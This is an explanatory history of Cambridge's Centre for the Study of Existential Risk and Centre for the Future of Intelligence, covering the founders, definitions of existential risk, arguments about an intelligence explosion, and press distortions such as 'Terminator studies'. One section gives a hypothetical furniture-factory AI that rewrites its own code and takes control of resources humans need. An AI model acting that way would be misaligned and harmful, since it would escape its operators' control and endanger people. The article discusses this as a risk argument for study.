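# The launch and press reception of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2012 to 2016

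## What were the two Cambridge centres, and what did "existential risk" mean?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. The university announced CSER in November 2012 as a proposal to study dangers that could end the human species, and newspapers called it "Terminator studies". CFI, which studies only artificial intelligence, opened in October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the four years between, a subject that one of the founders described as outside "serious" investigation gained staff and funding at Cambridge.

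CSER has the wider brief. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, the University of Cambridge's press release of 25 November 2012, listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence as fields where human technology might pose "extinction-level" risks. The list was still a plan at that point. CSER had founders and advisers, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to its *About us* page. The team later grew to fourteen full-time people, who study biological, environmental and AI risks and ways of managing extreme technological risk in general.

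CFI studied one item from that list, AI, and covered its benefits as well as its dangers. Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that CFI's purpose was to help people "make the best of the opportunities" of AI over the coming decades. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it with a ten-year grant of £10 million, and Cambridge ran it with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Some of its ten projects were technical, such as work on aligning AI with human values, which means getting a system to aim at what people want. Others dealt with AI and democracy, or with the stories people tell about AI. Much of this has little to do with extinction, and a question such as whether a machine-learning system treats people fairly would be odd for CSER to study but natural for CFI.

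Huw Price co-founded CSER and then became academic director of CFI, whose launch CSER lists among its own achievements. Price is a philosopher best known for his work on time and physics, and in 2011 he was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. CSER's other co-founders were Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. Rees, a cosmologist and at that time Astronomer Royal, had been Master of Trinity College and President of the Royal Society, and had written *Our Final Century* (2003) on catastrophic risk. Tallinn, a software engineer, had co-founded Skype, the internet telephone service, and had begun campaigning for serious discussion of AI safety.

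### Risks that are "our fault"

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay of 27 January 2013, Price (2013) wrote that by existential risks the three founders meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", because they arise from human technologies. This definition describes what the new centre would work on. Price did not deny that an asteroid or an extreme volcanic eruption could wipe people out, but he left such risks aside because scientists have studied them comparatively well and because they are arguably minor beside the technological risks, where most of the uncertainty lies.

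Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had defined "existential risk" in 2002, before either centre existed. His paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so an asteroid counts.

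Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes other than extinction, which is only one of the four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further change. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches that technology but wastes the result. For example, machines without consciousness might replace biological minds, so that there is great wealth but nobody to enjoy it. In "subsequent ruination", a civilisation reaches that technology and starts well, but then permanently loses its prospects.

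"Humanity" here is not limited to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom thought it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants altered themselves so much that biologists would class them as another species, and that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe. Price was more worried by that prospect. In his essay he asked who "we" would be once technology could reshape or surpass human intelligence, and he gave the loss of a fixed "we" as a reason for concern.

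Bostrom used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why extinction should be set apart from other terrible disasters. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the death of the last one per cent would prevent all the history still to come. On that view, it is worth funding research into disasters that will probably never happen. For someone who rejects it, extinction is one very large disaster among others, and its low probability is a stronger reason not to fund such research.

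In practice the founders and Bostrom worried about much the same things, since Bostrom also attributed the great bulk of the risk to human activity. He argued that people have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred, but we have no such record with technologies that do not yet exist. Limiting the term to risks that are "our fault" therefore excludes little that he would have made a priority.

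The two definitions differ over which outcomes count. The university's release spoke of "extinction-level" risks, and CSER's early website defined an existential risk as one that threatens "the existence of our entire species", so anyone who met the phrase through Cambridge in November 2012 would have taken it to mean human extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in January 2015, compared CSER's wording with Bostrom's and judged the narrower sense to be more common in the literature. Both senses are still in use. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, gives Bostrom's definition but reserves the term for scenarios that bear on extinction. CSER has since widened its own scope to include the collapse of civilisation.

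### AGI and the intelligence explosion

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, by accident or by misuse. In 2012 the argument for it rested on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Nobody had built one. Each AI system of the day did a particular job. The University of Cambridge gave financial trading and face recognition as examples, and Price added driving cars. No computer could write software as well as a human programmer, which the university singled out as the possible turning point. Price knew that sceptics held the field's poor record against it, and he granted that AI had not lived up to some of its hype.

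I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, made the argument that linked such programs to the end of the species. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

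One example of how this could go wrong is a computer that runs a furniture factory and has the single goal of producing as much furniture as possible. An ordinary program would adjust the saws and order the timber. A program with general intelligence could also work out that a cleverer controller would produce more furniture, and rewrite its own software to become one. Each new version could then find improvements that the previous one missed. In Price's essay, the story ends with the machine figuring out that it could raise output enormously by taking control of resources that people need to survive. It bears no malice, and it doesn't need to write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price called such machines "dumb optimizers" and reported that people who worry about AI often see accidents of this sort as the main threat.

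Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it might not. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, each generation will gain less than the one before and the process will eventually stop. Price conceded that progress might stall, either because biology had already reached some fundamental maximum or because working out how the brain works would stay beyond us for the foreseeable future. But he asked whether anyone would bet their grandchildren on that.

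The university's release also treated "AGI" as a new name for Good's ultraintelligent machine. But AGI only has to match people, while Good's machine would far surpass them. The intelligence explosion is the supposed route from the first to the second, so equating them assumes that the explosion happens.

The release also contained a smaller error, placing Good's paper in *New Scientist* when it had appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued for building such a machine rather than predicting disaster. Good wrote that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which he expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Cambridge's writer quoted the line about survival, then reversed it by asking whether human technology might instead end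 us.

### Who worked on AI risk in 2012

Two organisations were already working on existential risk when Cambridge made its announcement. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005. It studied the whole range of existential risks, much as CSER proposed to do, and produced 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters between 2008 and 2010. Its researchers included Anders Sandberg, a futurist, and Toby Ord, a philosopher. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The Singularity Institute, in California, concentrated on AI. It had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher without a university post, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

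So in 2012 the subject had one base in a British university and another outside the universities. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had remarked on how little systematic work existed on existential risk in general. He suggested this was because the gravest dangers came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was speculative and belonged to no single discipline, and thinking about it was depressing. Price met scholars in 2012 who still thought the field seriously understudied. Both men had an interest in this view, since Bostrom wanted to establish a field of research and Price wanted a centre. Still, the short list of institutions supports it, at least for AI; nuclear war and climate change had long had their own researchers.

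Price said in the university's release that if some of the risks were real, it made matters worse that they stayed outside "serious" investigation for what he called sociological reasons. He admitted that the ideas could seem far-fetched, like science fiction. He proposed Cambridge as the remedy, predicting that its age and scientific standing would give the questions prominence and respectability among academics and, by implication, in the press.

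### From the taxi to the opening

- **Summer 2011:** Price, on his way to the new post in Cambridge, shares a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen and hears his worries about AI.
- **1 February 2012:** Tallinn lectures on AI and the future of humanity for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). According to CSaP's *The intelligence stairway*, a lively discussion follows.
- **25 November 2012:** The university announces the proposal for CSER.
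- **27 January 2013:** Price publishes his essay in the *New York Times*.
- **January 2015:** CSER helps to organise a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter comes out of it in which thousands of signatories back research into safe and beneficial AI.
- **September 2015:** CSER's first postdoctoral researchers start work.
- **December 2015:** The university announces CFI and the Leverhulme grant, in a text that the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the same risks, also publishes.
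- **October 2016:** Hawking speaks at the opening of CFI, and the university publishes his words in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

Since November 2023, both centres have been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. In 2026 the Institute's *People* page listed Sonja Amadae as director of CSER, Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI, and Stephen Cave as CFI's academic director, Price's old post.

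## Why did Price, Rees and Tallinn want a centre at Cambridge?

On 30 August 2011 Jaan Tallinn told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon build machines cleverer than themselves, and that he feared these machines would then wipe out humanity. A physicist in the audience wrote up the talk the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She thought such machines were much further off than Tallinn believed, and she didn't take the danger very seriously.

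Huw Price was almost certainly at the same conference. Hebden (2015) reported in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen that year with another delegate, who turned out to be Tallinn. When Price asked what he did these days, Tallinn said that he spent much of his time trying to get people to worry about AI, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of cancer or heart disease.

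Tallinn had come to the subject in 2009, when a lawsuit over Skype kept him away from his daily work there. He read Eliezer Yudkowsky while looking for something else important to do. He later told Edge, an online magazine of interviews with scientists, that he saw at once what he could add. He put Yudkowsky's arguments into his own words and used his "street credibility" to get them heard.

Price had known about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion for years, but Tallinn convinced him in the taxi that it was worth his time. Price was impressed that a down-to-earth person from the software business thought it urgent. He soon began using his own reputation to give Tallinn's concerns credibility in Cambridge.

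Price took up the Bertrand Russell chair in October 2011. He noted that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from another technology, nuclear weapons. Price already knew Martin Rees and thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn, as he put it in his *New York Times* essay. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. According to Hebden, Price and Rees also arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, so that the three could meet.

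### The lecture of 1 February 2012

Tallinn gave a fully booked talk at Corpus Christi College on what he called the "intelligence stairway". At each step, a process that shapes the Earth's future produces an agent that is better at shaping it, and that agent takes over. Molecules that could copy themselves started evolution, evolution produced people, and people's technology now changes the planet faster than evolution does. The next step would be a machine more intelligent than its makers.

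CSaP, which hosted the lecture, reported that Tallinn expected this machine to arrive by accident, from a bug in a program. He estimated that about 300 people in the world might be able to create one, and he wanted a policy to regulate against such accidents. He did not claim to know the probability, only that it was above zero. CSaP also mistakenly described AGI as a self-aware machine, the kind people know from films. Tallinn's argument depends on how well a machine can steer the future, and it would be just as strong if the machine had no awareness.

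The technology writer John Naughton was there and described it in a post on his blog, Memex, titled *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*. He found the audience "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener, sceptical almost to the point of derision, thought Tallinn made far too much of chess programs and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another doubted that computers would ever understand context, and proposed that researchers make sure they never did. Naughton himself could not follow the reasoning that led from an intelligence explosion to an environmental catastrophe. His colleague Anil Madhavapeddy thought a very advanced AI would leave for richer resources elsewhere, such as the gas giants. He wrote that the danger that needed fixing was ordinary insecure software, and that AGI was "an unfortunate distraction" from it.

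Naughton didn't accept Tallinn's conclusion, but he went home wondering why people worry about runaway biotechnology and never about what those 300 researchers were doing. He had started to think somebody should look into the question.

Tallinn gave much the same talk elsewhere. Two weeks later he presented the stairway to an audience in Vancouver in *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012), and that July CSER's website carried a version from the University of Sydney. In Cambridge, though, two professors were ready to act on his argument. Hebden writes that the three agreed to found a centre when they met around the lecture, while Price later traced the first plans to conversations that spring. Both accounts can be true if the three agreed on the idea first and worked out the details afterwards. The project's website went up in June 2012, five months before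 the university announced anything.

### Three founders with different fears

Tallinn was the most worried about AI. Rees was more afraid of biological threats, and under his influence the website soon also covered synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) called himself "a follower" on AI. He was most frightened that a fanatic who thinks there are too many people on the planet would use an engineered virus as a weapon. Governments and most terrorists have avoided biological weapons because nobody can control whom a pathogen kills, but such a fanatic would not care. Making a nuclear bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, whereas many university laboratories already have what is needed to alter a virus. Rees doubted that governments could enforce rules on this worldwide, since they can't enforce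 their drug or tax laws either.

He also had a political motive that did not depend on any particular technology. As a student he had been involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in the 1980s he joined the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He wanted Cambridge to give governments more help with large policy questions. At a tenth-anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled that the three founders had different visions (CSER, 2021). One was a centre with strong links to the British government, which sounds like Rees's. Another was to give the topic more impact in the world, and the third was to do in-depth academic research.

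Price's views on AI fell somewhere between those of the other two. He had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and he said he had no great expertise. But he thought intelligence might well escape "the constraints of biology", and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through this in reasonable shape. He also knew that other informed people ranked the dangers differently. A Cambridge zoologist told him that designer bacteria were the thing to fear, and that AI seemed comparatively far-fetched.

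### Price's argument

Price's essay rests on three propositions. The first is that human intelligence is an accident of biology. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on a limited supply of calories, and evolve from whatever animals existed at the time. Nothing suggests that the result is the best possible design. The second is that this level of intelligence is nevertheless essential to us, because it explains why we dominate other species and is part of our sense of who we are. He compared it to a mountain whose height has not changed in the hundreds of generations that people have lived on it. The third is that technology will probably let us get around the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that can do what our minds do.

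If all three are true, something that has stayed fixed throughout human history is about to change. Price claimed only that it was far from clear that the result would be good, not that it would be bad.

Price expected people to attack the third proposition and answered three objections to it. Some critics say that nobody knows what intelligence is, so it means nothing to say a machine will have more of it. Price replied that we should ask what intelligence does. It lets people control their environment better than other species can, and we can ask whether machines could do that better still without using the word "intelligence". Other critics say that minds differ in some fundamental way from computers. Price answered that the difference may not matter. Even if no machine ever writes philosophy, machines would not necessarily be worse than us at controlling the planet.

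The remaining objection was AI's poor record. Price replied that brains show intelligence is possible, and that we can study how biology produces it. He also asked sceptics how far they thought machines could get, whether to the level of fish or of early mammals. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name the next thing that biology does and no machine could possibly do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

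This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks it is a very long way off. That sceptic can agree that a machine could in principle do everything a brain does and still expect it to take three hundred years, as some leading developers were estimating when Hebden wrote. Price's essay offers little against this view. He wrote that he saw no good reason to believe it would not happen on a timescale we care about, but that is not a reason to expect it. By 2017 Rees could point to two things that Price could not in January 2013: a program that had taught itself to play Go at a champion's level, and the commercial money that by then kept the field alive.

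Price's answer about control also has a gap. He foresaw that critics might find "control" as vague as "intelligence", and he replied that machines already control things, since they drive cars. But driving a car is very different from running the terrestrial environment. The example doesn't settle his disagreement with the sceptics, which was about whether skill at particular jobs ever adds up to that general kind of power.

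The second proposition shows only that the change would be enormous. Price also needed a reason to think that the new machines would harm us. The Copenhagen physicist doubted that they would, arguing that an intelligent species would understand that life is precious and takes a long time to create, so the safest course was to make the machines really intelligent. Price's reply would be the furniture factory, and he made the same point to the University of Cambridge using the example of gorillas. Gorillas are dying out because humans arrange the world to suit themselves, though hardly anyone involved hates gorillas. Price seems to have the better argument, since humans are the most intelligent species we know of and our intelligence hasn't helped the gorillas. But the example shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, and it leaves open how likely the machines are to harm us.

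Price thought he did not need to show that an AI disaster was likely. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison of work on AI risk to wearing a seat belt, which you put on even though you will probably not crash. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), he turned this into a general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough guide, he used commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He suggested that the acceptable risk of human extinction should be lower than that.

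The rule is sensible, but almost nobody can show that a speculative catastrophe has less than a one in 10 million chance of happening, so nearly every such catastrophe passes the test. Seat belts are an easy case because we know roughly how often cars crash and that belts usually help. Nobody knew how likely an AI catastrophe was or whether precautions would usually help. Someone still has to decide, without help from the rule, which of the many frightening possibilities deserve money and attention.

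### What the founders wanted from the name

The founders thought a centre could sort the risks worth studying from the rest. Rees (2014), in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, said he wanted to bring together the best scientific minds to make a register of new risks and separate those worth thinking about from those that belong in science fiction.

Respectable scientists kept away from existential risk. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalled telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that some of the things they wanted to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. From then on they thought of CSER as a "reputational counterweight" that would use the standing of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable, so that people could find out which ones mattered. Tallinn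 similarly told the anniversary panel that in 2011 the field had lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation, and that academics needed to see all three before they would bet their careers on it.

The founders chose their advisers for the same purpose. The board came to include Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI, synthetic biology and economics. Price told Hebden that they had deliberately picked "extremely well-respected" people to counter any impression of flakiness. He had already asked openly for "academic respectability" in the university's release.

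Price's complaint about "sociological reasons" rests on an argument about two kinds of mistake. Scientists can waste time on a danger that turns out to be imaginary, or they can dismiss one that is real. Science is good at avoiding the first mistake but slow to correct the second, because researchers who take up disreputable ideas damage their careers. The delay usually does little harm, since good ideas are eventually accepted, but a long delay in recognising a risk to the whole species might be fatal.

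The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the first mistake doing little harm. Publicity for one risk can draw attention away from another. Madhavapeddy made this point in 2012 about insecure software, and *Nature*'s editors made it in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. Price replied that we should care about both kinds of risk and that the same regulation has to deal with both, though he accepted that time and money are limited.

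### What a name can and cannot do

A university's name helps bring people together, which Rees calls its "convening power". In 2015 CSER held a debate on experiments in which researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had calculated that each year of this work in a single laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths, because an accident was unlikely but could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had co-authored the original study, replied that the research would show whether governments should spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. A campaign group could hardly have staged the same debate, because Smith would have had less reason to attend.

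A reader who saw "Cambridge" beside "extinction" could reasonably conclude that clever people thought the question worth asking, but not that Cambridge had found AI to be dangerous, because in 2012 nobody at the centre had yet done the research. The founders' standing came from other work, and the university's name did not make them experts on the subject. Rees is a cosmologist who most feared biological threats, and Price was a philosopher who had become interested in the subject through AI.

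In late 2011, as he was getting to know Tallinn, Price made a bet that tested how far reputation can be trusted. He and a physicist friend bet a dinner on two improbable claims. A team at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory had reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said he had a working "cold fusion" reactor, which would produce heat from nuclear reactions at close to room temperature. Most physicists had written off cold fusion after 1989, when other researchers failed to reproduce the first results. The friend backed the neutrinos because respectable scientists had reported them. Price backed Rossi because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas nobody had proved cold fusion impossible.

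The neutrino claim failed first, when the team found a loose optical cable. Rossi's claim lasted much longer. In December 2015 Price published an essay in the online magazine *Aeon* arguing that cold fusion was caught in a "reputation trap", in which scientists ignore new results because the field is disreputable, which keeps it disreputable. He was impressed that Swedish and Italian physicists with sound credentials had tested Rossi's device, and he expected the field to become mainstream soon. Rossi's backers then refused to pay an $89 million success fee, Rossi sued them, and they settled in 2017. Price went to a demonstration in Stockholm that November and was not convinced.

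Part of this supports the case for CSER. Physicists took the neutrino claim seriously enough to check it, and it was rejected within months. Few of them would examine Rossi's claim, and it persisted for years. If concern about AI risk is mistaken, the quickest way to find out is for good researchers to work on it, and they are more likely to do so at Cambridge than on an internet forum. But credentials only help get a claim examined, and they were misleading in both cases. The neutrino team was wrong, and the respected physicists who vouched for Rossi seem to have been wrong too.

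A shared reputation could also damage the centre. *Aeon* introduced Price as a Cambridge professor and academic director of CSER, and a hostile post on Why Evolution Is True, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), repeated both titles. Price's views on cold fusion had nothing to do with AI or pandemics, but the centre's name was now attached to them. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2025), in *Gatekeeping*, still use cold fusion as a case study in how scientists shut ideas out.

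Cambridge's name also did not bring in money or persuade everyone at the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, told Hebden that people wrongly imagine a university simply funds a centre with famous founders. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist who was working in a Cambridge laboratory when she first heard the term "existential risk", became one of CSER's earliest postdoctoral researchers. In her first week *Wired* ran articles about "supermen saving the world" and a top ten of risks, and she worried that people would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering" or a vanity project. She already knew Cambridge, so its name did little to reassure her. She changed her mind because the work became more serious.

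The founders believe that their plan succeeded. Price told Hebden in 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER", and Tallinn later said that having "Cambridge University" in the centre's title had helped the field's reputation. They were well placed to notice such a change, but they had also chosen the strategy. The official record has a similar weakness. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the national assessment of British research, lists the Future of Life Institute first among the organisations that CSER had influenced. The evidence for this is a statement by the institute's president, and Tallinn had co-founded both the institute and CSER.

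## What did Cambridge announce in November 2012, and what did newspapers print?

The University of Cambridge published its press release on Sunday 25 November 2012, and by early the next morning people were reading that Cambridge would open a "Terminator center". The release contains neither "Terminator" nor "robot". Journalists added both words within about a day, as they rewrote the release, interviewed the founders and borrowed from one another.

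### What the university announced

The university presented the project as a response to dangerous technology in general, but most of the release is about AI. It named biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, then added "even artificial intelligence", as if AI were the surprising item. Price is the only founder quoted directly, and he talks mostly about AGI. Tallinn appears because of his views on AI. Rees was more afraid of engineered viruses, but the release gives little more than his titles and the names of two of his books. A reporter who read to the end could reasonably have concluded that the new centre was mainly about AI.

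The release set out a short argument for worrying about them. Brains show that matter can think, and they fit inside a skull, so there is an upper limit on how complex a thinking machine would have to be. The power of computer chips was doubling every two years, in line with a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel. Price and Tallinn thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that limit.

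But Moore's prediction is about hardware. A computer as complex as a brain would still need the right program, and nobody in 2012 knew how to write one or how long it would take to find out. So the argument, like the one in Price's later essay, gives no date.

Price gave only a vague date for the great shift, "this century or next", a range of up to 188 years. He said that nobody could predict a disaster with certainty, and that this was why people should study the question. He asked only that we invest "a little of our intellectual resources" in making bad outcomes less likely.

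The university's own writer was less careful, stating that technology advances "for the most part unchecked and unabated", although new drugs, for example, need regulatory approval. Later that week, *Hasta la vista, humanity*, a feature in the free British newspaper Metro, printed "unchecked and unabated" as a warning from the researchers.

The university announced only a proposal. The three founders had come together "to propose" a centre, and the project was "in its earliest days". The project already had a website. According to The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, a copy of that site's text, the team was still preparing a prospectus for the centre and welcomed offers of support. Rees told io9, a science and science-fiction site, that they were "only just getting started".

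Many reporters confused the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). TNW's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) combined the project's name with the centre's initials, calling the research centre "The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk (CSER)". Metro quoted an AI expert, Massimo Barbato, as saying that "the research at Cambridge has come at the right time", although no research had begun.

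Cambridge's release referred to films before the newspapers did. The release's writer mentioned that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns on its crew. The picture at the top was captioned "Light cycles", the name of the motorbikes in the science-fiction film *Tron*. Price himself acknowledged that the ideas could sound like science fiction. This gave journalists some encouragement to compare the project with a film, though nobody at the university had suggested the film that became the usual comparison.

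### The agency story

The Associated Press, which supplies stories to newspapers and broadcasters worldwide, published a report the same Sunday. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, opened by asking whether computers could become cleverer than people and take over the world, or whether that was "just the stuff of science fiction". She correctly described the centre as a proposal and said its launch was planned for the following year. She used HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as her film comparison.

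Hui also quoted remarks by Price that are not in the release. He told her that once intelligence escaped biology, people would no longer be "the smartest things around", and that the danger would come from machines that were not malicious but whose "interests don't include us". This is the same idea as his gorilla example, and a clearer statement of his worry than anything in the release.

News outlets in several countries ran her story with few changes. In the United States, CBS News headlined it *Will artificial intelligence be the end of us?* and the Boston Globe *Will computers get smart enough to threaten us?* (2012). The Inquirer in the Philippines ran it as *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), and Dawn carried it in Pakistan. None of these headlines mentions a robot, though the Inquirer added a photograph of one.

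Hui misspelled Tallinn's first name as "Jann", which helps trace where her copy went. The misspelling appears in *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012), which the *Independent* published on the morning of 26 November. Legge kept Hui's quotations and her reference to HAL, added the Will Smith film *I, Robot*, and included a picture of a Toyota robot playing the violin. "Jann" also appears in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Satherley, 2012), written for New Zealand's 3 News. Satherley began with the plot of *The Terminator* and asked whether it could become a reality. He also wrote that computers might "somehow become self-aware", which Price had not told the AP.

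### How "dangerous" acquired a robot uprising

Other websites relied most on the BBC's version, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, which had a picture of the Terminator at the top. It was online by 26 November, when Waibel (2012) reposted part of it on the robotics site Robohub as *Robot uprising risk to be studied*.

The BBC reported that "the scientists" had said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a potential robot uprising. This closely matches a remark in the AP story, where Price told Hui that people tend to regard the concern as "flakey", but that since nobody knows how serious the risks are or how soon they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". The BBC also used other remarks from that conversation. The release has a less similar sentence, in which Price called it "an additional danger" for significant risks to stay outside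 serious investigation.

The BBC credited these remarks to a different agency, Agence France-Presse (AFP). Price may have spoken to both agencies, or the BBC may have named the wrong one, an easy mistake because the Inquirer and Dawn both ran the AP's text beside AFP photographs.

The BBC also quoted the centre's website, so that is another possible source. The founders had written there that the seriousness of the risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself "a cause for concern". This is the same idea, but the lines the press quoted from the site include nothing about dismissal being dangerous. Most likely, Price made the remark to an agency reporter, the BBC took it from the agency, and Price made the same point separately in the release.

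Price argued that people shouldn't dismiss a risk when they don't know how big it is. The BBC kept the word "concerns" but applied it to an uprising, which suggests machines that resent humans and rebel. Price had told the AP that the machines would not be malicious, and the BBC quoted this further down in its story.

Other sites then rewrote the BBC's report. Current's *I, Revolution* (2012) dropped the word "concerns" and warned against "writing off a potential robot apocalypse". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012), published on 27 November, went further and attributed the warning to Price, saying he had told AFP in an interview that dismissing a robot uprising would be "dangerous". It also put quotation marks around a whole sentence that was half the BBC's paraphrase and half Price's words. As a result, Price seems to talk about "robots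 and computers" becoming smarter than humans, though he never mentions robots in the AP's quotations.

The BBC also left AI out of the centre's list of risks, though its headline was about a robot uprising. The centre's website had named progress in AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. SiliconANGLE copied the shortened list in an article about the Terminator threat and called it the "four greatest threats" to humanity.

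### Who first printed "Terminator studies"?

The phrases "four greatest threats" and "Terminator studies" came from another set of stories. Anders Sandberg of FHI collected some of the headlines for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. One, from the *Daily Mail*, began "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" and promised a "new faculty", though no one had proposed one.

The earliest dated appearance of the phrase "terminator studies" is in Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, posted on a discussion site popular with programmers at 3.39 a.m. on Monday 26 November. It quotes an article about the centre without naming the newspaper. The next day Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), in India, printed almost the same sentences and credited the *Daily Mail*. The *Mail* had therefore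 very probably published its story by the early hours of Monday, and possibly on Sunday.

The *Sun* is the other candidate. Fox News reran its story as *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* (2015). The page is now dated October 2015, but it describes a centre that has yet to open, so the text must come from the original coverage. The *Sun* also wrote of "Terminator studies" and put the phrase "four greatest threats" in quotation marks, followed by "given as", as if the writer were borrowing someone else's list. Satherley's article, dated 25 November, credited the same phrase to the *Huffington Post*.

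On this evidence, the *Daily Mail* is the most likely origin of "Terminator studies", but the *Sun* may have printed it first, or both papers may have taken it from an uncredited source. It seems fairly clear that the phrase didn't come from Cambridge. The newspapers put it in quotation marks without naming anyone who had said it. Later writers treated the nickname as established. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, reported that the centre was "being dubbed" this, without saying by whom. In Italy, Blitz Quotidiano's *La rivolta delle macchine* ("The revolt of the machines") presented "Terminator Centre" as the centre's new name.

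The *Mail*'s writer had read the university's press release. The Millennium Post's version of the story repeats the university's mistake about where Good published his paper, and describes him in the university's words. The writer used the release's material on the intelligence explosion, but put a killer robot at the top of the story.

The "four greatest threats" were artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The university had not ranked any threats, and its release doesn't mention nuclear war. That item may have come from an interview with one of the founders, since *New Scientist* also listed it on 26 November. The list made it sound as if Cambridge had compared all the dangers facing humanity and put AI in the top four.

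The Slashdot item drew 274 comments. One of the most prominent threads began with a reader asking what AI was doing on the list, when it was "least likely to kill us all, seeing as it doesn't exist". Another commenter pointed out that none of the four was a "giant rock from space". These are sensible objections to a ranking of the greatest threats, but they don't apply to Cambridge's proposal, because the founders wanted to find out how serious the AI risk was and had deliberately left asteroids to other people.

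RTTNews' *Cambridge Univ To Open Center For "terminator-like Studies* carried the same list of four, but gave the centre's subject as "External Risk" instead of existential risk.

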